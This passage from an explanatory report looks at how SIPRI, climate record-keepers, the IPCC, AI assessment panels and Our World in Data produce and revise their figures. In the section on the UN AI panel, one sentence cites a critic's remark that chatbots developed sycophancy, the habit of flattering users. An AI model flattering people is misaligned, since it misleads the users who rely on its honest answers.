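| 2019, old method | $175 billion | $261 billion | 49% |
| 2019, new method | $175 billion | $240 billion | 37% |

The new method lowered the estimate of China's military spending for a single year by $21 billion, or 8%, although China's actual spending had not changed. SIPRI (2014) had already described the old method's margin of error as considerable, especially for research and development. A SIPRI researcher also acknowledged that the old method's estimate for research and development was rather large and would give China one of the world's highest ratios of research spending to weapons purchases. Tian and Su consider their new method an improvement, but they still see a problem in how little China publishes about specific spending categories.

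The revision also provides a little evidence about trust in SIPRI. *China's military modernization is a threat to global security* (2021), an opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, welcomed Tian and Su's analysis, although their lower estimate gave less support to the argument in the article's title.

Others think SIPRI's figure for China is far too low. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a laboratory that does much of its work for the US military, estimated China's 2020 military budget at about $500 billion, nearly twice SIPRI's figure and about 66% of the American budget. Much of the disagreement is about prices. SIPRI converts yuan into dollars at market exchange rates, but governments buy many military goods outside open markets, and a Chinese state company may charge the army much less than an American contractor would charge the Pentagon. The laboratory therefore built its own index of military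 costs. If a Chinese soldier costs a third as much as an American one, SIPRI's method counts three Chinese soldiers as one American, while a cost index is meant to count them as three.

The market exchange rate barely affects SIPRI's estimate of the share of income China devotes to its military, because SIPRI can divide yuan by yuan. The laboratory has the better argument when comparing what the two countries get for their money, and SIPRI's dollar figure probably understates what China's spending buys. The $500 billion figure may still be wrong, because it depends on the prices in the index, and China has released no fuller account of its spending that would let anyone test either number.

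### Arms transfers and the trend-indicator value

Prices are even harder to use as a measure of the arms trade. A government may sell fighter aircraft at a profit, sell them cheaply to an ally or give them away. It may include training and spare parts in the contract, and it often keeps the price secret. If SIPRI added up contract prices, a gift of 50 tanks would count as zero.

SIPRI invented its own unit, the trend-indicator value (TIV), which represents the military resources in a delivery, not the money paid for them. It starts with a core set of weapons with known production costs, then values other weapons by comparing them with that set on features such as weight, speed, range, payload, electronics and year of production. A weapon that has already served in another country's forces gets 40% of the value of a new one, or 66% if the supplier substantially refurbished it before delivery.

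Suppose a fighter is worth 50 million TIV when new. One country pays $1 billion for ten new ones, and another receives ten used ones as a gift. In money, the first transfer is worth $1 billion and the second nothing. In SIPRI's unit, the first is worth 10 × 50 million, or 500 million TIV, and the second is worth 40% of that, or 200 million. If the donor had refurbished the aircraft first, the gift would count as 330 million.

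The main objection is that the unit looks like a measure of military worth but rests largely on production costs and technical features, which are unreliable guides to how much a weapon matters in a particular war. The series also covers only major weapons, leaving out small arms, most ammunition and most services. SIPRI reported in 2025 that Ukraine had become the world's largest arms importer, a ranking that excludes the ordinary artillery shells its army depends on. Outsiders can look for evidence that a ship or a squadron of aircraft arrived, but the judgments behind its value are harder for them to check.

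SIPRI responds by recommending the figures for tracking the volume of transfers over time and calculating each country's share, and by warning against comparing them with GDP, military budgets or export earnings in dollars. This is a fair defense because a consistent scale can show a trend even if its weights are debatable. It is weaker if the kind of weapon that matters changes, because a shift from tanks to cheap drones could make a country's imports appear to shrink while its army became more dangerous. The unit's name also does little to prevent confusion, since SIPRI expresses the values in millions and a hurried reader can easily take them for dollars. SIPRI once issued a fact sheet on its sources and methods partly to prevent this kind of misreading.

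### What yearly revisions do to trends

Each spring SIPRI replaces its whole spending database. *Trends in World Military Expenditure 2025*, by Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026), covers 2016 to 2025, and its data supersede all the spending figures SIPRI had published before. The figures for the most recent years always change because governments first announce what they plan to spend and later report what they spent. SIPRI also revises entire series when it finds better sources. In *Sources and methods for military expenditure data*, Sköns and Stålenheim warned readers not to link one yearbook's data to those in earlier editions.

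SIPRI's estimates for China show how comparing figures produced with different methods can be misleading. SIPRI originally estimated China's military spending in 2019 at $261 billion. Its figure for 2020, produced with a new method, was a little over $250 billion, judging by Johns Hopkins APL's comparison. Together, these figures make it look as if spending fell, but SIPRI's revised figure for 2019 is $240 billion, so spending rose.

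A trend claim is therefore reliable only when every year in it comes from the same edition. The claim that world spending rose in 2025 for the eleventh year running qualifies, because SIPRI recalculated the earlier years too. Because of such revisions, a politician's claim from 2018 may no longer match the database even if it quoted SIPRI accurately at the time, so a fact-checker needs the old edition to check it. Revisions can come quickly. SIPRI (2026) corrected a figure for Belarus on the evening of the day it released the new data. Even after decades of revision, SIPRI gives no world total for any year before 1988, because it lacks data for the Soviet Union.

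SIPRI's nuclear tables carry a similar risk. In January 2026 the world's military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads, roughly 130 more than SIPRI's estimate for a year earlier. Kristensen and Korda (2026) explain in *World nuclear forces* that their Russian figure rose partly because they reassessed it using new information, and partly because Russia added or upgraded launchers during the year. Some of the apparent growth is therefore a correction to the earlier estimate, and a headline about 130 more warheads would need to include that explanation.

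### One warhead estimate published twice

Kristensen and Korda write both the yearbook's nuclear chapter and the Federation's count, and a footnote explains that the chapter's tables summarize their work for the Federation. The main text, however, uses phrases such as "SIPRI estimates" and describes a State Department report as confirming "SIPRI's assessment". A reader who skips the footnote could easily think that SIPRI had counted the warheads independently.

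People commonly check a number by looking for a second organization that agrees with it. If a journalist finds that the Federation's figure for Russia is close to SIPRI's, the match doesn't show that either is right, because the same people produce both figures and any error they make would appear in both places. Publication by SIPRI does add the work of its editors and a far larger audience. In the week SIPRI launched its 2025 yearbook, which included the new nuclear data, more than 8,500 media outlets cited it.

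The Federation relies on private donors and SIPRI largely on governments, so a critic cannot explain the published number simply by pointing to one group's funders. But the yearbook does not provide a second count, in which separate analysts would make their own judgments about how many warheads each missile carries.

### Policy advice, NATO and the institute's standing

SIPRI publishes policy recommendations as well as data, and some of the people who compile the figures also write the advice. In 2025 Nan Tian and Xiao Liang, who helped write the annual spending release, published a paper on shifting military spending toward sustainable development. A United Nations report on the same theme drew extensively on SIPRI's data that September. Readers who want larger defense budgets have some reason to wonder whether the institute's sympathies affect its choices in doubtful cases.

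Advocates of stronger defense also use SIPRI's work. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, cited its research on the arms industry in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, which called for more investment in defense. So did Sauli Niinistö, Finland's former president, in a report on preparing Europe for war and other crises. SIPRI's estimate of China's military spending is also well above Beijing's own figure, which would be hard to explain if SIPRI were biased toward disarmament. But the Johns Hopkins estimate is higher still, so other critics could complain that SIPRI makes a rival look weak.

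Sweden was not in any military alliance when it founded SIPRI, but it joined NATO in March 2024. There is little evidence that this has made Russia, China or nonaligned countries trust the institute less, though that might be expected. SIPRI's board had a Russian member, Vladimir Baranovsky, in 2021 and has none now, but there was already no Russian on the 2023 list of members, before Sweden joined. Board members also serve limited terms, so his departure may have been routine.

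SIPRI staff gave a briefing at NATO's command in Virginia in 2024, and the 2025 review names NATO and the European Union among the bodies that SIPRI's experts briefed. However, SIPRI was using NATO statistics long before Sweden joined the alliance. SIPRI also kept up contact with experts from China and Russia. In June 2023 it held a workshop on cyber threats with perspectives from China, Russia, Europe and the United States, and in 2024 it brought together more than 35 experts from the same places for a two-day meeting on reducing cyber risks.

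TASS, Russia's state news agency, still reports SIPRI's figures. In April 2026, two years after Sweden joined NATO, it covered the 2025 military spending total and named SIPRI as its source. This shows that Russian media still find the figures useful, but not that Russian officials consider SIPRI impartial.

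## Climate models, the IPCC and the AI panels modeled on it

SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists publish the same team's estimate of the world's nuclear warheads. The average temperature of the Earth's surface, the starting point for climate policy, has more independent support because eight groups calculate it separately. Climate modelers check their projections against these temperature records, and the IPCC summarizes the published research for governments. Since 2023, several groups have tried to build a similar panel for AI.

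### Eight records of one temperature

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather and climate, combines the eight datasets each January. WMO (2026) put the average temperature for 2025 at 1.44 °C above the 1850–1900 level, with an uncertainty of 0.13 °C. 2025 was the second-warmest year on record in two datasets and the third-warmest in the other six. In all eight, the three warmest years were 2023, 2024 and 2025.

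Six of the global temperature datasets come from the European Union's Copernicus service, the Japan Meteorological Agency, NASA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), Britain's Met Office with the University of East Anglia, and Berkeley Earth, a nonprofit in California. The other two are a Chinese dataset and a British-American one. A government that distrusted the American figures could use the Chinese ones and would find much the same warming.

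The eight datasets are not fully independent. Six of them use largely the same thermometer readings from weather stations, ships and buoys. Agreement among these six shows that the way each team fills gaps and corrects for changes in instruments makes little difference to the result, but it could not reveal a fault in the thermometers they all use. The other two datasets are reanalyses, which, as WMO explains, combine past observations, including satellite data, with a model. Their agreement with the other six is better evidence because they use more kinds of data.

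Shared data also means that a problem at one provider can affect other records. The Trump administration has cut NOAA's funding, according to Health Policy Watch's *Despite La Niña, 2025 Was One of Warmest Years on Record*. If NOAA stopped publishing its temperature record, seven others would remain, but NASA builds its own from station and sea-surface data that NOAA compiles.

As with SIPRI's spending figures, estimates of change over time are more reliable than estimates of the level. WMO estimated the average temperature in 2025 at 15.08 °C, with an uncertainty of about half a degree, roughly four times that of the figure for warming. A thermometer on a hillside may be a poor guide to the valley's temperature, but if the hillside is a degree warmer than it used to be, the valley probably is too.

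### A critic's own count

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the older temperature records had serious problems. Critics had complained that cities grow around weather stations and warm them, that many stations are badly sited, and that the record-keepers had picked which stations to include. In 2010 he and his daughter Elizabeth set out to test these complaints, starting the project that became Berkeley Earth. They recruited about ten scientists, including Saul Perlmutter, who won a Nobel Prize in 2011.

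The money came from people who disagreed about climate policy. The largest gift was $150,000 from the Charles Koch Charitable Foundation, about a quarter of the $623,087 total that Drumm (2011) reported in a guest post on a law professor's blog. The foundation's founder made his fortune in oil, and it had supported opponents of mainstream climate science. Bill Gates gave $100,000, according to The Register (2011). Before the group had released any findings, the liberal blogger Joe Romm questioned its motives because of the Koch money.

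In 2011 Muller told a House of Representatives committee that his team saw a warming trend "very similar to that previously reported by the other groups". The next year he called himself a "converted skeptic" and wrote that humans were almost entirely the cause, in an article reproduced in Legal Planet's *Muller Serves Up a Koch Zero, No Ice* (2012).

Climate scientists learned little from the result. Peter Cox of Exeter University called it "not exactly a surprise", quoted in Inside Climate News' *New Analysis of Global Temperature Record Confirms the World Is Warming*, and criticized the team for announcing it before peer review. But the confirmation meant more to outsiders than another from an established group would have, because Muller had expected to find errors and his largest donor did not stand to gain from a confirmation.

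It is harder to say whether the record changed many minds. Richard Lindzen, a skeptical scientist at MIT, told KQED that the warming since 1950 was a fact and nothing new. The Koch Foundation said it was proud to support the research, but pointed out that the team had not studied ocean temperatures or the cause of the warming. Many skeptics accepted Muller's first result but still disputed how much of the warming people had caused. The record's more lasting use has been as one of the eight.

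### Running many models on the same inputs

Scientists estimate future warming with climate models, computer programs that divide the atmosphere and oceans into boxes and calculate how heat, air and water move between them. Modelers must use formulas to approximate clouds and other features smaller than a box, and they adjust the formulas so that the model behaves realistically. A model may therefore reproduce past temperatures partly because its builders tuned it to do so.

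Comparing models is one way to see the effect of these choices. In 1995 the World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates international climate research, started the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). A small committee of scientists designs experiments, and modeling centers around the world run them on their own models. In the sixth round, each center had to simulate a world without industrial emissions, one in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, one in which it quadruples at once, and the actual climate since 1850. Most also ran scenarios of future emissions.

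CMIP has every center use the same figures for greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and the sun's output, so differences between the results come from the models or from natural variability. The centers save their output in a common format in a shared archive, where anyone can download each model's results by name, so a center cannot leave an odd result out of the average without others noticing.

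Climate models are not fully independent, because many share code or were developed from the same older model. If twenty of them agree, that may be equivalent to agreement among far fewer independent models.

### Checking old projections against later temperatures

Agreement between models does not show that they are right. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020) compared projections published between 1970 and 2007 with what happened afterwards. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues searched the literature for papers that gave both a projected global temperature and the carbon dioxide levels behind it, and found 14 projections in 11 papers. They added the main projections from the first three IPCC assessments, for a total of 17. They analyzed the fourth assessment separately because ten years was too short to judge it. Each comparison ran from the year of publication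 to 2017 or to the end of the projection, and used five temperature records, including Berkeley Earth's.

The team first compared projected and observed rates of warming. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates included zero. Ten of the 17 projections met this test, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

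This test punishes modelers for failing to predict how much people would emit, which is not a question about the climate. The second test therefore compared warming with forcing, the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the balance of energy entering and leaving the Earth, in watts per square meter. The team calculated an "implied transient climate response", which is roughly the warming to expect by the time carbon dioxide has doubled:

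implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If a model projected 0.9 °C of warming from 1.8 watts of extra forcing, but the world emitted less and warmed by 0.6 °C from 1.2 watts, the projected warming would be 50 percent too high. The implied response would still be 1.85 °C in both cases, so the model's physics would be right. Of the 17 projections, 14 passed this test.

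The team also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 on both tests, but individual projections could score very differently on the two.

| Projection | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
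| Hansen and colleagues, 1981, scenario 1 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| First IPCC assessment, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Mitchell's projection looks excellent on the first test but not on the second. Like several others from the 1970s, it assumed that the atmosphere adjusts at once to extra carbon dioxide, which exaggerated the warming because the oceans absorb heat for decades. It also left out all other greenhouse gases, which made the projected warming too small, and the two errors roughly canceled out.

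James Hansen's 1988 projection matters more politically, because he presented it to Congress. His middle scenario, which he thought the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%, and critics have cited this as proof that climate models predict too much warming. Hausfather and colleagues attribute much of the gap to forcing, which grew 27% faster in the scenario than in reality, and they class the projection as consistent with observations after adjusting for this. That verdict is a little generous, because the model still produced about a fifth too much warming for its forcing (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21). It is classed as consistent because the uncertainty in the observations is wide enough to cover the difference.

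Gavin Schmidt, one of the four scientists who did the check, works at the NASA institute where Hansen built his model. A skeptic could object to that connection, but could also rerun the check, because the team published its code and data. The check covers only global average temperature, so it is little evidence of how well models predict rainfall or the climate of a particular region. It found no sign that the models had systematically run too hot or too cold. The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, a figure in its sixth assessment, reuses the comparison with an updated temperature record.

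### When some of the new models ran too hot

A climate model's sensitivity is the warming it eventually produces if carbon dioxide doubles. In the sixth round of CMIP, sensitivity ranged from about 1.8 °C to 5.6 °C, and several well-regarded models were above 5 °C. Measured warming and evidence from ancient climates made values that high unlikely. In its fourth assessment, the IPCC had based its main temperature projections on an average that counted each model equally. Doing so again would have raised the projected warming because of models that IPCC scientists doubted.

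For its sixth assessment, published from 2021, the IPCC instead combined the models with observed warming and its own assessment of climate sensitivity, which it put at a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 °C to 4 °C. The report explained the change, and the results for each model stayed in the public archive, so anyone who thinks the hot models are right can still use them. But the adjustment moved the projections away from a simple average and toward expert judgment, which is harder for outsiders to repeat. Hausfather, Schmidt and other scientists later warned that some researchers were still averaging all the models and so overstating the effects of climate change.

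### Who writes an IPCC report, and who approves it

The WMO and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988 to assess existing research on climate change. It has since published six full assessments, and a seventh is under way. Its three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and how to adapt to them, and ways to reduce emissions.

The IPCC's 195 member governments take part at almost every stage. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025), a study meant to help design a panel on drug-resistant infections, lists the steps. Governments decide to produce a report, elect a bureau of scientists to lead it, approve its outline and nominate authors. The bureau then picks authors from the nominations, considering expertise, region and gender. Expert reviewers and governments comment on the drafts,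 and the unpaid authors revise them. The secretariat in Geneva has only 15 staff.

At the end, government delegates go through the *Summary for Policymakers* line by line and must agree on each sentence. They do not do this for the full report, which can run to thousands of pages. The summary may not contradict the full report or include anything without a basis in it. Scientists can also veto a change that does not reflect the science, as Bommasani (2025) points out in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, a paper on what AI researchers could learn from the process.

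A government that has approved a sentence in the summary will find it hard to dispute that sentence later in treaty negotiations, and Bommasani cites research that credits the summary with a "perceived binding force". The first assessment, in 1990, helped bring about the UN climate convention, and the fifth preceded the Paris Agreement of 2015. Scientists interviewed about their IPCC work for *A Model at its Limits* (Bremer and Wagner, 2025) said the panel convenes governments as well as producing reports. Bremer and Wagner think the agreement with governments is arguably a greater achievement than the reports that get the headlines.

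The two rules protect better against false additions than against deletions, because a summary can lose an inconvenient sentence and still be accurate. Bremer and Wagner's interviewees said that delegates asked to delete text more often than to add it, and that statements about carbon dioxide emissions and fossil fuels were disputed most. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed charts that grouped emissions by countries' income, which could have been used to argue over who should cut emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that the Summary for Policymakers deserved to be called a summary by policymakers. The charts stayed in the full report, which few officials read.

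Approval also takes time. An assessment cycle lasts five to eight years, and each summary needs a session of a week or more, which often overruns. The delay has done limited damage in climate science because the main findings change slowly. In AI, the best model available when drafting started might be obsolete before delegates approved the summary.

### A wrong date for the Himalayan glaciers

The best-known IPCC error came from the working group on the effects of climate change, not from governments. In 2007 the group wrote that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. Glaciers that size could not melt so fast. The date came from a 2005 report by WWF, an environmental group, which had taken it from a 1999 *New Scientist* article based on an interview with one Indian glaciologist. Reviewers, including the Japanese government,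 had questioned the passage in draft, but it stayed in.

In 2009, a paper for India's environment ministry disputed the melting, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010. The claim was not in the *Summary for Policymakers*, so line-by-line approval neither caused the error nor could have caught it. The IPCC had failed to trace a reference back to its origin, as think tanks do when they repeat a newspaper's claim about an Indian missile.

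The same report also contained a smaller error, giving the share of the Netherlands below sea level as 55% when the right figure was 26%. A Dutch government agency had supplied the 55% figure, which also included land at risk of flooding from rivers.

In November 2009 somebody had already published emails stolen from the University of East Anglia, whose climate researchers help produce the British temperature record. Inquiries found no fabrication, but one criticized the researchers for not being open enough with their data. Many people saw the emails and the glacier error as one scandal because they came so close together.

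In March 2010 Ban Ki-moon, the UN secretary-general, and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, a body representing national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. Its committee, led by Harold Shapiro, a former president of Princeton, reported in August. It judged the assessment process successful overall, but found that editors had not made sure authors answered reviewers' comments, and that some authors had claimed "high confidence" for statements with little evidence. It recommended an executive committee, a policy on conflicts of interest, a limit of one assessment per chair, consistent terms for uncertainty and clearer marking of sources that had not been peer-reviewed.

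By 2012 the IPCC had adopted most of this, along with a procedure for correcting errors. Pachauri stayed until 2015. The reforms seem to have worked, since no error in the fifth or sixth assessments has been as notorious, though the IPCC was also easier to criticize in 2010. It probably helped that the IPCC invited outsiders to examine it within months of admitting the mistake.

### An institution at its limits

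The more recent complaints come from people inside the IPCC. Between October 2024 and January 2025, Bremer and Wagner interviewed nine scientists who had contributed to its reports, four of them to all six assessments. They describe an "identity crisis". Scientists are supposed to be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive", so they can describe what different levels of emissions would do but cannot tell governments which to choose. The interviewees valued this rule because it gives the reports legitimacy, but several also found it frustrating because governments had agreed to the findings for decades while emissions kept rising. Some contributors to the physical science reports wonder whether that work is finished.

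They also said that the reports lean toward caution. The IPCC leaves out the extreme ends of the range when it summarizes many model results, and authors prefer statements in which they have high confidence. A reader planning for a disaster might care most about the outcomes the summary omits. The treatment of the hot models is an example, although in that case the authors had independent evidence against the extremes.

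The study is based on only nine interviews, and Bremer and Wagner call it a pilot. Six interviewees were based in Europe, and five had worked on the physical science, where the case for declaring the job finished is strongest. The interviews do show that experienced authors hold these views, and some of the complaints are older. A 2022 article by three scientists had already argued that the IPCC's bargain with society had broken down.

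The United States has stopped taking part in the IPCC. In February 2025 the Trump administration kept American officials from attending a panel meeting in Hangzhou, and in January 2026 the president ordered the country to withdraw from the panel, the UN climate convention and dozens of other international bodies. American scientists can still contribute, and an alliance of universities has been nominating them. But the country with the second-largest emissions will not take part when delegates approve the next summaries, and its officials will feel less bound by the wording. The approval process was supposed to commit governments to the wording, but it can do so only while they choose to take part.

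### Panels for AI

In 2023, several people suggested an equivalent of the IPCC for AI. The most prominent plan was *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (Suleyman, Cuéllar et al., 2023), which the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published that October. Mustafa Suleyman ran the AI company Inflection, and his co-authors included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The AI executives' involvement may show that they took the risks seriously. But while oil company executives did not propose the IPCC, some of the people designing the AI panel ran companies it would assess.

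Less than a week later, at an AI safety summit in England, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments would support an international report on the subject. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, led the report. The first full edition, in January 2025, had 96 expert contributors, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations. The second came out in February 2026. Between the two, Bengio's team published two shorter updates because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

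The United Nations General Assembly then created its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 without a vote. The Assembly appointed the 40 members the following February by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the panel, which released a preliminary report on July 1, 2026.

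Neither body copied the IPCC's most distinctive feature, line-by-line approval by governments.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Governments nominate, an elected bureau selects | The chair recruits writers, and governments nominate advisers | The secretary-general recommends, the General Assembly appoints |
| Who has the last word | Governments on the summary, with a veto for scientists | The expert writers | The panel's members |
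| How often | Every five to eight years | Yearly, with updates | Yearly |

This makes the AI reports much faster, but no government has committed itself to their findings, and ministers can ignore any paragraph they dislike. The Safety Report's writers had full control over the text, so nobody can accuse governments of watering it down or cite it as something they have accepted.

### For and against an "IPCC for AI"

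The case for copying the IPCC rests partly on the needs of countries that have no AI industry. Most governments cannot test a frontier model or employ people who could, and without a common assessment they would depend on the companies' accounts. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Rebecca Finlay (2026) contrasts the UN panel, which all 193 member states established, with a G7 meeting where heads of state sat with technology executives while everyone else looked on. Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies. Hughes and colleagues also argue from experience that officials are more likely to use an assessment if they helped make it.

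Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, distinguishes between producing evidence, gathering it and reaching a scientific consensus on what it means. He calls the Safety Report the best available collection of evidence on AI policy, but says that no body exists to form a consensus, and he would like NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to do it. AI researchers disagree sharply. Some expect machines to replace all human labor within a couple of years, and others expect an important but ordinary technology. He answers that climate scientists also disagreed at first and reached agreement only through sustained work.

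That comparison is only partly convincing. Climate scientists were arguing about a physical system that follows fixed laws, and a few more decades of temperature records could settle much of the dispute. Researchers who disagree about AI in 2030 disagree partly about what companies will decide to build. Bommasani himself notes that seeking consensus tends to play down extreme possibilities, and that AI experts differ most about extreme risks. A panel that reported only what everyone accepted would therefore say little about those risks, which led Sunak to call the summit.

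The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns against regulation, published *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* soon after that summit. The paper argues that the IPCC's reports are too pessimistic and play down uncertainty, that scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments can fill the author teams with people who share their politics. It also warns that an AI panel could grow into a regulator that approves models before companies release them.

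The charge of pessimism is the weakest. Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic overestimate of warming, and IPCC authors complain of the opposite bias. The charge of groupthink is harder to dismiss, because Bremer and Wagner's interviewees also said that certain senior authors dominated meetings, and the Himalayan date stayed in the report despite reviewers' objections. Governments would find it hard to stack the panel. They nominate authors, but the bureau selects them, and 195 governments with opposing interests would struggle to push in one direction. The risk is probably greater for AI, since one or two countries have most of the experts. No panel has acquired the power to approve AI models, and the Safety Report and the UN panel can only publish.

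In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026), who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, objects to the definition of AI in the UN panel's first report. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works toward "human-defined objectives". The UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither people nor objectives. Salvaggio says this treats the systems as if they came from nowhere. When the panel writes that chatbots "developed" sycophancy, the habit of flattering users, it leaves out the companies that trained them on people's ratings and then released them. He also complains that the report relies on benchmark scores without explaining how little they may measure.

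Salvaggio's comparison of the definitions is easy to check and supports him. He is less persuasive when he treats the omission as a failure to be neutral. A definition of a technology need not say who is to blame for it, and the report states elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. Salvaggio considers the IPCC the better model because it keeps reminding readers that people cause global warming. But its approved summaries are hardly more specific about who is responsible than "human activity". In 2014, delegates took out charts that divided emissions between groups of countries. A panel that needed governments to approve its text would probably find it harder to name companies than the UN's AI panel does.

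### What a panel can use when companies hold the evidence

The IPCC can assess climate science without doing its own research because most of that research is public. Government agencies and universities produce most of it, journals publish it, and anyone can download the temperature records and model output. An AI panel that relied on the same kind of public literature would have little to assess, because companies decide what to release, and neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel can compel them to release more.

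The Safety Report therefore accepts sources that have not been peer-reviewed. Its writers judge each one on originality, impact and how openly it describes its methods, limitations and opposing views. This is sensible, since requiring peer review would exclude nearly everything recent. But it recreates the conditions of the Himalayan error, in which a claim gained authority as it passed from one publication to another. The InterAcademy Council recommended marking such sources clearly. For AI, it would help to also tell readers whether a finding came from the company that made the model, from a tester to whom the company gave access, such as METR, or from people who didn't need permission. Policymakers could then see when several reports rely on one company's measurements.

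Governments could collect the data instead. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the United Nations would write a common framework and each country would gather, analyze and report its own information. The World Health Organization monitors epidemic risks in this way, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses national self-assessments of nuclear risk. This arrangement would cost the United Nations less than doing the work itself. But most governments do not have the information either, and few have the legal power to demand it. Countries with the most AI companies would have the most to report. The United States, which has the largest share of the industry, voted against appointing the panel.

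Since the late 1990s, the IPCC has had a task force, less well known than its big assessments, that writes the methods governments use to calculate their greenhouse gas emissions. The IPCC does not measure the emissions or check the results, but its shared methods make countries' figures comparable. An AI panel could likewise set methods without seeing any company's secrets. For example, it could specify how to count the computing power used for training, or what a developer must disclose about a test for the score to be meaningful.

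Bommasani suggests that consensus begin with two questions. The first is which tests of AI models are valid and what they cost to run. European law requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them according to the "state of the art", but researchers have not agreed what that is. The second is where to set the thresholds that decide which developers a law covers. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, and researchers still dispute whether compute is a good stand-in for risk. Both questions depend more on published arguments and experiments than on confidential data, so a panel could make progress on them now. It could not say how capable an unreleased model is, or how quickly a company is progressing, unless the company chose to share that information.

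## Our World in Data

Our World in Data mostly republishes other organizations' figures as charts that people without statistical training can read, whereas the IPCC reviews research and decides what it supports. It has more than 14,000 interactive charts on over 120 topics, including child mortality, carbon emissions and AI. Most of the data comes from bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN and the World Bank, according to its *About* page.

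Staff at Our World in Data download a dataset, standardize country names, convert units and often calculate rates per person, so that users can compare places and years on one chart. Each chart's page names the original source, describes the processing and links to the code, so critics can find out whether a mistake came from the source or from Our World in Data. Anyone may reuse the charts for free if they give credit, although the original providers' terms still apply to their data.

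Processing choices can change a figure considerably. During the pandemic, many governments reported the share of eligible people they had vaccinated, which often meant adults only. Our World in Data's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Vaccinations* page uses the whole population instead, because eligibility rules varied between countries. If a country had vaccinated 90% of its adults, and adults were 75% of its people, the government could correctly report 90% of eligible people and the website could correctly report 67.5% of the whole population.

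### Who runs it and who pays

Max Roser, now a professor at Oxford, began working on Our World in Data in 2011 and launched it in 2014. Oxford researchers contribute the scientific content, and the charity Global Change Data Lab owns and publishes the website. Roser runs the charity with the economist Esteban Ortiz-Ospina. The charity chooses its own trustees, whereas the Swedish government appoints SIPRI's board. Our World in Data's *Board of Trustees* page lists Hetan Shah, who heads the British Academy, as chair, and Andrew Dilnot, a former chair of the UK Statistics Authority, among the other trustees.

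The charity's income was £4.2 million in 2024, up from £2.4 million a year earlier, according to Global Change Data Lab's *Trustees' Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2024). About two-thirds was restricted grants, which the charity must spend on work the donor chose. The Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation funds data and research on public health and development, and the Wellcome Trust funds work on mental health, climate change and infectious diseases. Another £315,623 came from 908 individual donors.

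Donors can influence which subjects get the most attention without changing any figures. GiveWell (2024), a nonprofit that recommends where to give, supported an unrestricted grant of $400,000 partly because it understood that most large donors paid for particular projects and neglected overheads. It disclosed that Rachel Glennerster, a trustee of the charity that received the grant, also sat on GiveWell's research council, and that it had not discussed the grant with her.

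### Leaving the WHO's case counts

At the start of 2020 the team had eight people, who updated most charts once a year. When COVID-19 spread, they began publishing daily figures. The WHO released its case counts as tables in PDF files, and Roser and his colleague Hannah Ritchie spent many early mornings typing them out. *How our team at Our World in Data became a global data source* (Mathieu, Dattani and Rodés-Guirao, 2024) recounts that some global totals did not match the sum of the country figures, and that some cumulative death counts were lower than the previous day's.

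On March 18, 2020, the WHO moved the daily cutoff for its reports from 9 a.m. to midnight, Central European Time. As a result, two consecutive reports both included the hours between midnight and 9 a.m. If a country found ten cases an hour, each report would show 240 cases, but 90 of them would appear in both. Readers could no longer tell how much of a change from one day to the next was real.

That night the team compared the WHO's figures with those from Johns Hopkins University and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), an EU agency. They found no major differences and switched to the ECDC the next afternoon. Our World in Data's *COVID-19 deaths and cases* page attributes the switch to the overlap and the earlier small errors, and does not accuse the WHO of hiding anything. All three sources depended largely on reports from national and local authorities, so their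 agreement was limited reassurance and could not show how many infections those authorities had missed.

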